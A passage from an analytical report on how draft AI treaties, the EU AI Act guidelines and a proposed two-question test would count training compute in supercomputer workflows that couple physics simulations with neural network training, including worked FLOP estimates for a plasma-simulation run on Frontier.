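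Most of the models trained on about 6,400 questions. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. That is only about four more correct answers on a test of 77 questions, but all five models improved, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter model gained the most on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems, where its score rose from 34 to 52 percent.

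The model also improved on mathematics, from 78.4 to 82.8 percent on a standard set of 500 problems, although it had trained only on simulated mechanics. This matters for an AI agreement because a physics simulation helped make a general-purpose model better at other things, whereas a flow network trained on simulations still only models flow. The gains were modest and the models were small, but nothing in the method limits it to small models.

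### Language models that only direct simulations

A language model can also run simulations without learning from them. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes an AI agent that, when asked to study a material, looks it up in a database, writes the input files for a DFT program, reads the results and uses them to set up a molecular dynamics simulation. The agent chooses each step, but its weights stay fixed, so all of its own computing is inference.

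The distinction can be hard to see from outside, because a fixed model can also use feedback. Cai and colleagues compare their work with CodePDE, in which a language model writes a solver, runs it, and uses error messages and comparisons with a reference solution to write a better version. This feedback changes only the text the model is working from. Cai and colleagues' system also runs the programs its model writes, but it uses the results to change the model's weights, producing a new model that anyone with a copy can use for other work.

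## Why a whole job cannot be labelled training or simulation

Supercomputer centres already keep a record of every job, so the easiest way to apply a limit on training would be to give each job one label. Under this job-level rule, the user or an inspector marks every job as either "training" or "simulation", with ordinary inference in the second group. All the computing in a training job counts toward the limit, and none of the computing in a simulation job does:

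counted training = L₁C₁ + L₂C₂ + L₃C₃ + …

Here C₁ is all the computing in job 1, and L₁ is 1 if that job is labelled training and 0 otherwise. The other terms work the same way.

The rule works well for jobs that do only training or only simulation. For example, the training of the chemistry model UMA-M and the calculations behind its data ran on different machines, so each would be easy to label. For jobs that do both, the rule needs an extra convention. Either any job that includes training counts as training, or each job takes the label of whichever activity used more of the machine.

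If "training" means only the network's own arithmetic and updates, without the simulation, labelling whole jobs can make the count inaccurate. An agreement could also count simulations that feed a network, but job labels would not capture these consistently, because the result would depend on how researchers divide their work into jobs.

### Five cases that break the rule

One job can run both a simulation and the program that trains a neural network. In the Recycler's largest run, the trainer had 32 of the job's 1,056 nodes. Rao and colleagues limited their jobs to five hours, so this one used at most 5,280 node-hours, of which at most 160 went to training. If the whole job is labelled training, all of its node-hours count, 33 times as many as if the trainer had run as a separate job. The original plan was to use separate jobs, with the same physics and neural network, but a restriction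 in Frontier's network led to a single job.

Labelling each node instead of each job doesn't always solve this, because one node can run both programs. In the earlier Frontier workflow, simulation and training each had half of every node. Kelling and colleagues had the programs share nodes to limit data traffic, although separate nodes would have been easier to set up in Slurm. Because the split was even, a node couldn't be labelled by the program that used more of it.

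A single process can also do both simulation and training, as in the cylinder run on Aurora, which the scheduler records as one program. Better timing would not fully settle how to label such a job, because the solver's forward and reverse sweeps take most of the time and the training gradient depends on both sweeps.

Limits on training usually apply to one model, and researchers often train one model across many jobs. Rao and colleagues first trained their network on a small stored dataset. They then ran a chain of jobs, each with between 8 and 128 simulations, and started each job from the latest saved copy of the network. If the number of simulations doubled each time, the chain had five jobs, and the last had just over half of the trainer nodes used across the chain. Counting only that job would miss nearly half of the streamed training. Time limits on shared machines make such chains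 normal, so labelling each job is not enough to find a model's total training.

The balance can also change during the run. Colmena's molecule search moved nodes between scoring, simulation and retraining, so no label a user picks at the start fits every phase. In *Workflow Archetypes White Paper*, Bard, Groves and colleagues (2023) describe a more extreme case that they expected the next supercomputer at NERSC, a computing centre in California, to support. A simulation using up to the whole machine detects that the neural network inside it needs updating, saves its state and pauses. A set of training runs with different settings then takes over the machine for about five minutes, after which the simulation restarts with the new weights. The whole workflow ends after ten hours. This is a planning scenario, and the paper does not give the number of updates.

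### Counting too much or nothing at all

The table shows the result of each labelling convention. For the NERSC scenario, it assumes that the training stays inside the simulation's job.

| Run | Share used for training | Count if any training earns the label | Count if the larger share decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycler, largest run | 3% of nodes | 33 times too high | Zero |
| Earlier Frontier workflow | 50% of GPU dies | 2 times too high | No answer |
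| NERSC scenario, one update | 0.8% of the time | 120 times too high | Zero |
| NERSC scenario, one update per hour | 8% of the time | 12 times too high | Zero |

Overcounting would mostly hurt ordinary science. A machine that does 10¹⁸ FLOP per second reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest ban threshold among the draft agreements, in less than 12 days. If any training made a whole job count as training, a two-week simulation on such a machine could exceed the limit because it included one tiny network. The researchers would have a strong reason to move the network to a separate job, even if that slowed their work.

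Labelling a job by its larger share creates the opposite problem, because a large amount of training can go uncounted. Joubert, Messer and colleagues, in *Learning to Scale the Summit*, describe a training program for electron microscopy that ran on 4,600 nodes of Summit, an earlier supercomputer at Oak Ridge. It peaked at 2.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, mostly because it used low-precision arithmetic. If the machine sustained that speed, training on 40 percent of it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. None of that training would be counted if simulations filled the other 60 percent, so a developer could hide training by running simulations that nobody needed.

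### Smaller units

An agreement could count something smaller than a job, or follow the model from one job to the next. The table compares four options.

| Problem | Job step | Processor-hour | GPU operation | Model's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs in one job | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved if it includes updates |
| Two programs on one node | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved if it includes updates |
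| One process does both | Not solved | Needs timers in the program | Partly solved | Partly solved if it includes updates |
| One model, many jobs | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| Balance changes during the run | Solved if each phase is a new launch | Solved | Solved | Solved if it includes updates |

Counting by job step would need the least new record-keeping. The scheduler would have to log when each program started and ended and which processors it held. Someone would also have to declare what each program does, since a program's name is weak evidence of that. The Recycler's simulations and trainer already run as separate steps. Kelling and colleagues also launch their two programs separately, because they need incompatible software.

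Steps become less informative as developers make their workflows faster. Balin and Simpson say that starting programs repeatedly can slow a workflow considerably, and they advise users to reuse running processes. A process that keeps running could simulate a molecule, retrain a network and simulate another molecule, all within one step.

Counting processor-hours requires a log of which task held each GPU or CPU core, and for how long. Colmena's messages already supply part of this log. Counting this way handles shared nodes and changing phases, but time on a processor is a poor measure of work done. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) reports that about 75 percent of jobs on Argonne's Polaris used their GPUs for half of their running time or less. A GPU counted as in use whenever it was running anything, so even these figures overstate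 the work done.

Training also wastes processor time when copies of a network wait for each other, as in the Recycler's largest run. An agreement that counted processor-hours would also need a way to convert between CPU-hours and GPU-hours. The same problem made OMol25 hard to compare with the training of UMA-M.

A GPU runs a sequence of small programs called kernels, such as one that multiplies two tables of numbers. Counting at this level requires a trace that lists each kernel, the process it belongs to and the arithmetic it did, and for a long run that trace is enormous. Counters built into the GPUs give a smaller summary. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used them on NERSC's Perlmutter supercomputer to measure how evenly a job's GPUs shared the work, how steady their activity was, and whether arithmetic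 or memory access limited their speed. If half of a job's GPUs simulate while the other half train, these measures might show two distinct groups.

They would still not prove which group was training. Memory access limited 81 percent of the Perlmutter jobs, while Joubert and colleagues note that neural network programs are typically limited by arithmetic on each device. A job limited by arithmetic is therefore somewhat more likely to be training, but it could also be inference or a simulation that multiplies large matrices, as NeuralGCM's solver does.

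A full trace has a similar weakness. A backward pass does not prove that a job is training, since UMA-M also uses backward passes to calculate forces. A parameter update is much better evidence, but it is only a tiny part of the arithmetic, so someone must still decide how much of the preceding work to count as training. In the cylinder run, that work includes the reverse sweep through the solver.

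None of these units connects one job to the next. To do that, an agreement needs a history of the model, in which the entry for each saved copy lists the copy it came from and the job that produced it. If each entry also gives the number of updates and the batch size, the history can be used to calculate the amount of training. In the Recycler's largest run, 256 copies of the network each used 32 samples per update, or 8,192 samples per update in total. Multiplying this by the number of updates and the FLOP per sample gives the FLOP used to train the network, without counting the work of the 1,024 simulation nodes.

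A history also shows where training branched. Rao and colleagues' run with 256 simulations, and a second run with 128, started again from the initial copy instead of continuing the chain. Adding up every job in the project would therefore overstate the total for any one of the resulting networks. It is harder to decide whether to count abandoned branches, or the networks that the copper search used only to choose data. The NERSC scenario also trains several versions of a network, and the simulation may need only one of them.

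The main drawback is that the history comes from the developer's own software, whereas the scheduler's records come from the computing centre. Some laboratories may have to keep part of such a history anyway. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order that started the US government programme, calls for provenance tracking for the programme's initial data and models.

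Of the four, a model history with update counts comes closest to measuring what a training limit is meant to restrict. Job steps and processor-hours are too coarse to replace it but could show whether a declared history is plausible, since a trainer cannot do more arithmetic than its processors allow.

### If coupled runs are rare

This record-keeping may be unnecessary if few runs mix simulation and training. An agreement could then label almost every job as one or the other and handle the mixed jobs by hand.

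Figures from Summit give this argument some support. In their May 2024 slides, *A Performance Deep Dive into HPC-AI Workflows with Digital Twins*, Gainaru, Podhorszki and colleagues put coupled runs at 2 to 4 percent, pure machine learning at 46 percent, and programs with some part replaced by machine learning at 18 to 20 percent. The slides give no denominator, so these could be shares of jobs, projects or computing time.

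They cite a study in which Joubert and colleagues classified projects from 2019 to 2022 by reading their proposals and sometimes checking publications or asking staff. The study did not measure runs. It counted projects, or the hours granted to them in advance, across 662 project-years. About a third actively used machine learning, and another 8 percent had a looser connection, such as past or planned use. If the 2 to 4 percent refers to these machine learning projects, coupled work made up about 1 or 2 percent of all projects.

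The method could err in either direction. Joubert and colleagues put each project in one category based on its most prominent use of machine learning, so a project that mainly ran a network inside its solver and sometimes retrained it would not appear as coupled. A project that did appear as coupled may have run mostly ordinary simulations. They chose not to measure how much computing time machine learning used, partly because a network can matter a great deal to a project while using very little computing time.

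A job label would probably have been right for the great majority of Summit's jobs in those years, but a small share of jobs can contain a large share of the computing. The Recycler's largest run alone used more than a tenth of Frontier. The Summit figures also come from a time when nobody had a reason to hide training inside a simulation, and a rule based on the larger share would give people a reason to do so.

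Coupled runs have probably become more common since then. Joubert and colleagues already expected loops between simulation and learning to increase. Tummalapalli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that workflows that mix simulation, training and inference are becoming standard practice, and their conference abstract calls coupled workflows "the major workloads" that supercomputing centres will have. A course at Argonne, ATPESC's *Tools to Couple Simulation and AI* (2025), describes more groups connecting AI to a simulation while it runs. These statements come from people who build or teach the tools, and none includes a percentage.

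The Genesis Mission will probably have a similar effect. The order requires a shared platform for "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference", and the platform's data will include synthetic data made on the Department of Energy's computers. The department's slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), group training, inference and simulation as services of one science cloud, and list fast surrogates and digital twins among the methods for the programme's 26 challenges. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, describes a planned fusion platform that combines supercomputer codes with foundation models, surrogates and digital twins.

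The programme's first year of awards covered 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). This figure counts all the funded projects, not just those with coupled workflows. Many may train on stored data or only use finished models, and a single label for the whole job would work well for those.

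The label could therefore remain as a first sorting step. Jobs that only simulate or only train would keep a single label. A simulation job that included any training would need update counts and a model history, but the whole job would not count as training. On Summit, this requirement would probably have affected only a few percent of projects. It would affect many more if the Genesis projects couple simulation and training as widely as the plans suggest.

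## What draft treaties and laws count as training

Update counts and model histories only help if an agreement also defines which computation counts as training. Scher and colleagues include a definition in their draft treaty. The European Union's AI Act already uses another, explained in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Erben, Negele and colleagues give a third in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. All three count the network's own forward passes, backward passes and updates, but they treat the simulation that supplies the data differently.

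The draft treaty and the AI Act also attach very different consequences to the count.

| Text | Training FLOP | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Above 10²² | The government must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it |
| Draft treaty | Above 10²³ | Ban, if the run trains an existing model further |
| Draft treaty | Above 10²⁴ | Ban on any training run |
| AI Act guidelines | Above 10²³ | A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose |
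| AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties |

### "Any computational process"

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by other search and learning methods. They describe parameters as those of a neural network, so fitting a polynomial surrogate would probably fall outside the definition. Their definition of AI is much wider and includes systems that learn from experience, which would cover a network that predicts fluid flow. They concede that this definition may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe software, such as spellcheckers.

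Whether a simulation counts depends on how broadly "computational process" is interpreted. It most clearly counts when the network sits inside the solver, as in NeuralGCM or the cylinder run, because the gradient passes through the solver's arithmetic and the solver is therefore part of the process that optimizes the parameters. Counting the solver could determine whether NeuralGCM needs approval. Its whole training took at most 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and was probably above the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. The network's share was at most 2 × 10²² FLOP, so it could be above or below the threshold.

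The Recycler is much harder to classify. Its simulations ran on 97 percent of the nodes and sent their data to a trainer on the rest. A narrow reading would count only the trainer, because the simulations supply its input but don't optimize anything. The whole job could also be read broadly as one training process, since the simulations and the trainer started together, exchanged data throughout and were used to produce a network.

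The draft contains evidence for both readings. Scher and colleagues list data generation in their definition of the methods used to create frontier models but not in their definition of a training run, which suggests that they did not mean to count it as part of a run. But the latter definition does include reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", in which a model generates its own training data by playing against itself, and neither method can work without producing data.

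The most consistent interpretation is that data generation counts when the model takes part in it. That would include the simulations used to score Cai and colleagues' solver-writing language models, and probably the quantum calculations that the copper networks selected. It would exclude the OMol25 calculations, which served many models and mostly finished before UMA-M's training began. The Recycler would be borderline, because its simulations ran alongside the training but used random laser settings. The draft assigns a technical body to propose changes to such definitions, and this one would need changing before anyone could apply it to a supercomputer.

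Scher and colleagues are clearer about failed attempts. Their draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", in which developers train many versions of a network to find good training settings. Yuval and colleagues trained about 50 to 100 versions of their rainfall model to find one that stayed stable. If those attempts formed one search, the draft would count them all. Erben and colleagues treat abandoned branches as general research, so they would count only the version that the developers kept. The European Commission also excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them.

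### Counting 64-bit arithmetic

An operation in a simulation can also count for more than one in neural network training under the draft treaty, because of how the treaty treats numerical precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the number of operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Developers therefore can't lower their count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, because each operation still counts as one. Solvers usually work in 64 bits, so each of their operations would count as more than one.

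How much more depends on what "equivalent" means, which the draft leaves open. Its measure of chip capacity is speed multiplied by the number of bits. By that standard a 64-bit operation equals four 16-bit ones, so in the cylinder run each fluid operation would count as four and each 32-bit network operation as two. If "equivalent" referred to speed on the same chip, the factor could be far larger. The GPU in the silicon-surface study does 64-bit arithmetic at about 1/32 of its 32-bit speed, so one 64-bit operation would count as at least 32.

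For large datasets, this conversion matters as much as the definition of training. The OMol25 calculations took roughly 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, mostly in 64-bit arithmetic. Multiplying by four gives 9.6 × 10²³, just below the draft's limit, but the estimate is uncertain and the converted figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10²³ to almost 3 × 10²⁴. A treaty that counted data generation and converted FLOP by bit width might therefore have banned UMA-M, even though training the model took at most a hundredth of the limit.

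The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The same solver run could therefore have a count four times as high under the draft treaty as under European law, even if both included it.

### Supercomputers under the draft treaty

The draft's monitoring rules apply to machines as well as training runs. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Their examples include "every supercomputer". A government would have to declare the building that houses such a machine, update a register of its chips every 90 days and accept continuous checks on their use. A centre that only ran weather simulations would have the same basic duties as an AI company, though the draft allows different checks for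 machines that are unlikely to do AI work.

It also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computing hardware, because mixing them could make checks harder. Coupled workflows often depend on having both together. Balin, Shao and colleagues' flow solver ran on each node's CPU cores while the training ran on its GPUs. Scher and colleagues accept that separation is not strictly necessary and that its inconvenience may outweigh the benefit.

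Training runs above 10²² FLOP raise a harder problem, because the government must report each run before it starts and provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. This is demanding but possible for a network trained on stored data. In the Recycler, most of the data did not exist until the run was under way, and the buffers soon deleted it. In an active learning loop, the developers do not know at the start which calculations they will run.

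The draft would let the technical body approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, but it makes no similar allowance for data. Inspectors could perhaps accept the solver's code and the permitted range of inputs in place of the data itself, since these determine what data the solver can produce. The draft would need a provision of this kind to cover coupled runs.

### Exemptions for science

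The draft's article on research permits and encourages work on specific applications, including climate modelling and materials science, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. But that article restricts research topics, and the FLOP limits are in a different article with no matching exemption. A climate group could be free to study a new method and still need approval to train a large model with it.

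The limits could be relaxed only through what Scher and colleagues call carve-outs. The technical body could grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. China or the United States could veto any carve-out. A carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The list does not name scientific simulation, but a weather or plasma model seems a strong candidate for the "other activities" the director considers safe.

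Without a carve-out, the consequences could be severe, because under the draft any unauthorized AI development over its limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, even if the network can only predict rain. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses that need further study and present the text as an illustration for negotiators.

### Why most scientific models fall outside the AI Act

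European law avoids much of this difficulty by classifying models partly by what they can do. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because image and video generators can be used for many tasks.

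One of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to represent weather patterns or physical systems, closely fits scientific computing. The model exceeds the compute figure tenfold, but it does not generate language, or images or video from text, and it can do only a narrow set of tasks. It is therefore not a general-purpose model, and the duties for such models do not apply. They would not apply to NeuralGCM, UMA-M or the Recycler's network either, for the same reasons, however anyone counted their simulations.

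The criterion is a guide and has exceptions. A model that produces text only by transcribing speech is out of scope even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while a model that misses the criterion is still in scope if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The draft for public consultation proposed a compute figure of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the smaller models behind it were unrepresentative, because academic and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

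Simulation therefore matters under the AI Act mainly when it helps to train a language model. The European Commission counts computer code as text, so the language models that learned to write solvers meet the language condition, as do the models that learned mechanics from simulated pulleys and springs. Both groups of models were built from existing ones, and the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that developers who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. A future model that could both discuss physics in English and predict the behaviour of a fusion plasma would itself be in scope.

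### Does the Commission count solver output?

For models in scope, the European Commission uses two counts of compute. Developers count only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates when checking whether a model passes 10²³ FLOP. This excludes the compute a solver uses to generate data for later training. They count cumulative compute, which is a wider total, when checking whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

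A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, counts activities meant to improve a model before its release as part of training. It gives synthetic data generation as an example. Synthetic data is data produced by a computer, usually by running another AI model. The Commission's annex turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities.

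The specific rule on synthetic data is narrower. If the data is not publicly accessible, developers must count the "forward passes used to generate the data", including those for samples they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the forward passes for all 100.

Only neural networks have forward passes, so the specific rule, taken literally, doesn't cover a fluid solver or a DFT program. The annex also lists compute that developers may leave out, such as safety evaluations, reward model training, and generating publicly accessible synthetic data, but it doesn't list solvers.

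That leaves the general rule, which seems to cover private solver data. If a company ran simulations to produce examples for a language model and kept the examples to itself, the simulations contributed to the model's abilities, and nothing in the annex would exempt them merely because a solver did the work. Their compute would therefore probably count toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If the company published the examples, the exemption for public synthetic data would probably apply, although the Commission does not define synthetic data and seems to have had the output of AI models in mind.

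This interpretation has not been officially tested. The wording comes from the Commission's July 2025 text, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates the formal enactment to November of that year. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

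So far, the gap in the wording makes almost no numerical difference. In Cai and colleagues' training, the simulations used at most about a ten-thousandth as much arithmetic as the training did. The gap would matter if a developer trained a language model on the results of large fluid or quantum simulations.

### The two-question test

Erben and colleagues wanted a rule that would survive new training techniques, so they begin by counting everything that contributes directly to the parameters of the final model. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

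1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for this particular model that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. They include the second question because some data has little value for training any other model, so the compute that produced it belongs to the model that used it. They leave out the compute that produced a standard dataset because anyone can reuse it.

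The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network suggested moves. A search program then explored how the game might continue and chose a better move, and the network trained on that choice. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took about 10¹¹. Generation therefore took about 540 times as much computation as training, so counting only training would leave out more than 99.8 percent of the total.

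Erben and colleagues count all of it. The search started from the network's own outputs, so the positions depended on its training up to that point and would be much less useful for training a different network.

In physics, the test treats identical calculations differently. In their copper loop, Zhang and colleagues ran DFT on 7,646 arrangements of atoms that their networks had selected. Erben and colleagues name active learning as something to count, so these calculations would presumably be included. If another group had already published DFT results for the same arrangements and Zhang and colleagues had downloaded them, the final network would have the same training data and abilities, but the DFT calculations would not count, because they would belong to a standard dataset.

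The reason behind the test doesn't fit this case very well. A DFT result for copper is equally correct for every model, and another group could train on it. The networks influenced which arrangements to calculate, but not the results. AlphaGo Zero's moves depended much more on its network. Erben and colleagues may have meant to count only the work of selecting the data, since people often supply the answers in ordinary active learning. In the copper loop, that would exclude the DFT and count only the exploration, which takes much less compute.

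A developer who wanted a low count could also exploit the words "current state". Earlier networks chose the copper data, and the final network was trained only after that search had ended, so its own state never influenced any of the calculations. The developer could therefore argue that the answer to the second question is no, even though active learning is on the list.

The Recycler shows the opposite mismatch. Its simulations did not update the network, and their random settings did not depend on it, so both answers are no and the 1,024 nodes of simulation are not counted. Yet the trainer soon deleted most of the data, so nobody else can reuse it, and Erben and colleagues give that as a reason for counting something. They also mention processes "intrinsically linked to the training loop", a phrase an inspector might use to count the simulations. If Rao and colleagues let the network choose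 the laser settings, as they plan, the second answer becomes yes, and the same simulations on the same nodes would count because the program that picks their inputs had changed.

### The 20 percent rule

Erben and colleagues let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the training compute, so that they don't have to record every small operation. They chose 20 percent because two standard ways of estimating a model's compute still differ by almost that much after averaging. The authority could still ask for details if it saw a particular risk.

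The rule is sensible for language models, because the main training dominates the total. It would let Cai and colleagues ignore their simulations, for example. It works badly where data generation dominates. Training on AlphaGo Zero's moves took about 0.2 percent of the combined arithmetic, so the rule as written would let its developers skip detailed tracking of the parameter updates. In the silicon-surface study, exploration and fine-tuning together took 2 percent of the GPU-hours. Erben and colleagues can hardly have intended to exempt parameter updates from detailed tracking. An agreement that borrowed the rule for scientific computing would have to require records of parameter updates, however small their share.

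The table applies the definitions to the simulation's arithmetic in each kind of workflow. The European column uses the cumulative count and applies only to models that are in scope, which excludes most scientific models.

| Workflow | Draft treaty | European Commission | Two-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored simulations, published (OMol25) | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Stored simulations, kept private | Probably not | Probably | No, if others could reuse them |
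| Simulations stream to a trainer, with random inputs (Recycler) | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |
| The model chooses the calculations (copper loop) | Probably | Probably, if private | Yes, if the test covers more than selection |
| The gradient passes through the solver (NeuralGCM) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A simulation scores the model's output (solver-writing models) | Probably | Probably | Yes |

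The NeuralGCM pattern is the only one that all three definitions classify clearly and in the same way. A treaty that copied any of them would therefore settle this easiest case but leave its inspectors to argue about the others.

### Can anyone isolate the cost of data?

The main practical objection to counting data generation is that nobody can reliably separate its compute from other compute or assign it to a model. Erben and colleagues set out this objection as it applies to synthetic text. They say their approach to measurement agrees with many practices of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies.

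Developers use compute to train the model that writes synthetic text, to run that model, and to train a new model on the result. They also throw much of the text away. One developer may generate ten answers and keep the best, while another generates a hundred and keeps one, so two similar examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce. The data may be years old, and it may come from companies that publish no compute figures. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed. Even with complete records, nobody knows how to divide the compute that trained those 17 models among all the models that later learned from their answers.

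On the other hand, leaving out data generation can badly understate the effort behind a model. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case, but OMol25 also probably took far more arithmetic to generate than UMA-M took to train. The recital in the AI Act supports counting data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The European Commission has also answered part of the objection by having developers count discarded samples, so it no longer matters how many they rejected.

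The objection about measurement is weaker for simulations than for text. A solver needs no training, so the first of the three quantities doesn't have to be measured, and existing records often give the solver's running time. Measurement is harder when the solver and the network share a process. Erben and colleagues note that an estimate based on hardware use can't show what particular operations were used for, and that current tools can't measure a GPU's utilization separately for several programs. The Commission lets developers choose between a hardware estimate and a calculation from the model's design, with an error margin of 30 percent. In NeuralGCM, the solver does about 84 percent of the forward computing. A hardware estimate would include that share automatically, but a calculation for the network alone would leave it out.

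Dividing up the compute used to produce shared data remains as hard for simulations as for text. The reply about effort also has a weakness, because a limit on training compute is meant to track what a model can do. Erben and colleagues base the link between compute and ability on evidence from language models, mostly from their initial training. No comparable evidence exists for solver arithmetic. Huang and Stuart's surrogate became more accurate with more simulations, but it could still only predict flow through rock. A large simulation total therefore shows that a model took a lot of compute to make, but it is poor evidence that the model is generally capable.

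The Commission's exemption for public data avoids having to divide the compute behind OMol25 among its users. The Commission was concerned that synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This is a real concern for text on the internet, but a simulation dataset normally comes with the name of the solver and its settings. A company close to 10²⁵ FLOP could probably also use the exemption to keep the compute for its simulations out of its total, by publishing the results before training on them.

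## Five counting rules applied to one run

The draft treaty, the European guidelines and the two-question test differ on when a simulation counts as training. The easiest way to see how much this matters is to count one run in several ways and compare the results. The largest run of the Recycler is a good example because its developers documented it in some detail and it used far more nodes for simulation than for training. Its 256 plasma simulations occupied 1,024 of Frontier's nodes and streamed data to a network that trained on another 32.

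### The formulas

1. Job capacity is everything the job's hardware could have done: C₁ = M_job × P × t
2. Trainer capacity is everything the training processors could have done: C₂ = M_train × P × t
3. Training arithmetic is only the forward passes, backward passes and updates: C₃ = U × B × F
4. Chosen simulation is the training arithmetic plus any simulation whose inputs the network chose: C₄ = C₃ + S_chosen
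5. All simulation is the training arithmetic plus every simulation that produced training data: C₅ = C₃ + S_all

M is a node count, P the top speed of one node in FLOP per second, and t the running time in seconds. U is the number of parameter updates, B the number of examples in each update, and F the FLOP for a forward and backward pass on one example. S is the solver's arithmetic. F excludes the arithmetic of the update itself, which is negligible.

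The two capacity rules are crude versions of a standard method. Erben and colleagues multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve. Training a language model typically achieves 20 to 60 percent. The capacity rules assume 100 percent because an outsider may be unable to measure the real figure, so they overstate the computation in an ordinary language-model run by a factor of about two to five.

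Rao and colleagues give no FLOP total for the Recycler. The totals below are new estimates based on their description of the run, the chip maker's specifications and typical speeds for plasma codes. These estimates assume the job ran for its full five-hour limit, or 18,000 seconds. If it finished sooner, every total would be proportionally lower.

### What the hardware could have done

A Frontier node has four AMD MI250X GPUs. AMD lists each one's top speed as 383 trillion FLOP per second at half precision (16-bit numbers).

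- One node: 4 × 3.83 × 10¹⁴ = 1.53 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
- Job capacity: 1,056 × 1.53 × 10¹⁵ × 18,000 = 2.9 × 10²² FLOP
- Trainer capacity: 32 × 1.53 × 10¹⁵ × 18,000 = 8.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The draft treaty requires a report and written approval above 10²² FLOP, and job capacity is almost three times that. The job would have reached 10²² FLOP after 1 hour and 43 minutes, whatever programs it was running.

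But the Recycler's trainer used 32-bit numbers rather than half precision. AMD lists 95.7 trillion FLOP per second for 32-bit matrix multiplication, a quarter of the 16-bit speed. Erben and colleagues advise using the top speed for the number format that the training actually used. At the 32-bit speed, job capacity falls to 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the reporting level, and trainer capacity falls to 2.2 × 10²⁰. But the draft treaty converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, job capacity goes back up to 1.5 × 10²². So even under the simplest rule, whether this run needs approval depends on which listed speed the inspectors use and on what the treaty means by "equivalent".

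### The network's own arithmetic

Rao and colleagues give the width of the network's layers but not the number of weights. They built it on MuViT, a network for microscope images, and that design fills most of the gap. Dominguez Mantes, La Manno and Weigert (2026), in *MuViT*, list 25.24 million weights for an encoder with 12 layers of width 512. That is about 2.1 million per layer, or 8 × 512². Their decoder, which reconstructs the hidden parts of the image, has two layers. If the Recycler's layers have the same proportions, the network looks like this:

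| Part | Weights | Patches it processes per cube |
|---|---|---|
| Input projection (1,944 numbers to 1,024) | 2.0 million | 512 |
| Encoder, two layers of width 1,024 | 16.8 million | 51 or 461 |
| Projection from encoder to decoder | 0.5 million | 51 or 461 |
| Decoder, two layers of width 512 | 4.2 million | 512 |
| Output projection (512 numbers to 1,944) | 1.0 million | 512 |

The 1,944 numbers are the nine field values in each of a patch's 216 cells. The total is about 24.5 million weights, which is tiny compared with language models.

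The middle rows have two values because Rao and colleagues describe the training in two ways. Their diagram shows the encoder receiving 10 percent of the patches, which is 51. In parts of the text, they write that training hides only 10 percent, which would leave 461. The two descriptions give results that differ by more than a factor of two.

1. One cube: at 6 FLOP per weight per patch, the passes take 2.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP with 51 patches and 7.0 × 10¹⁰ with 461. The network also compares patches with one another, which adds roughly a tenth, so F is about 3 × 10¹⁰ to 8 × 10¹⁰.
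2. One update: 256 copies of the network each process 32 cubes, so B is 8,192 and an update takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 6.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
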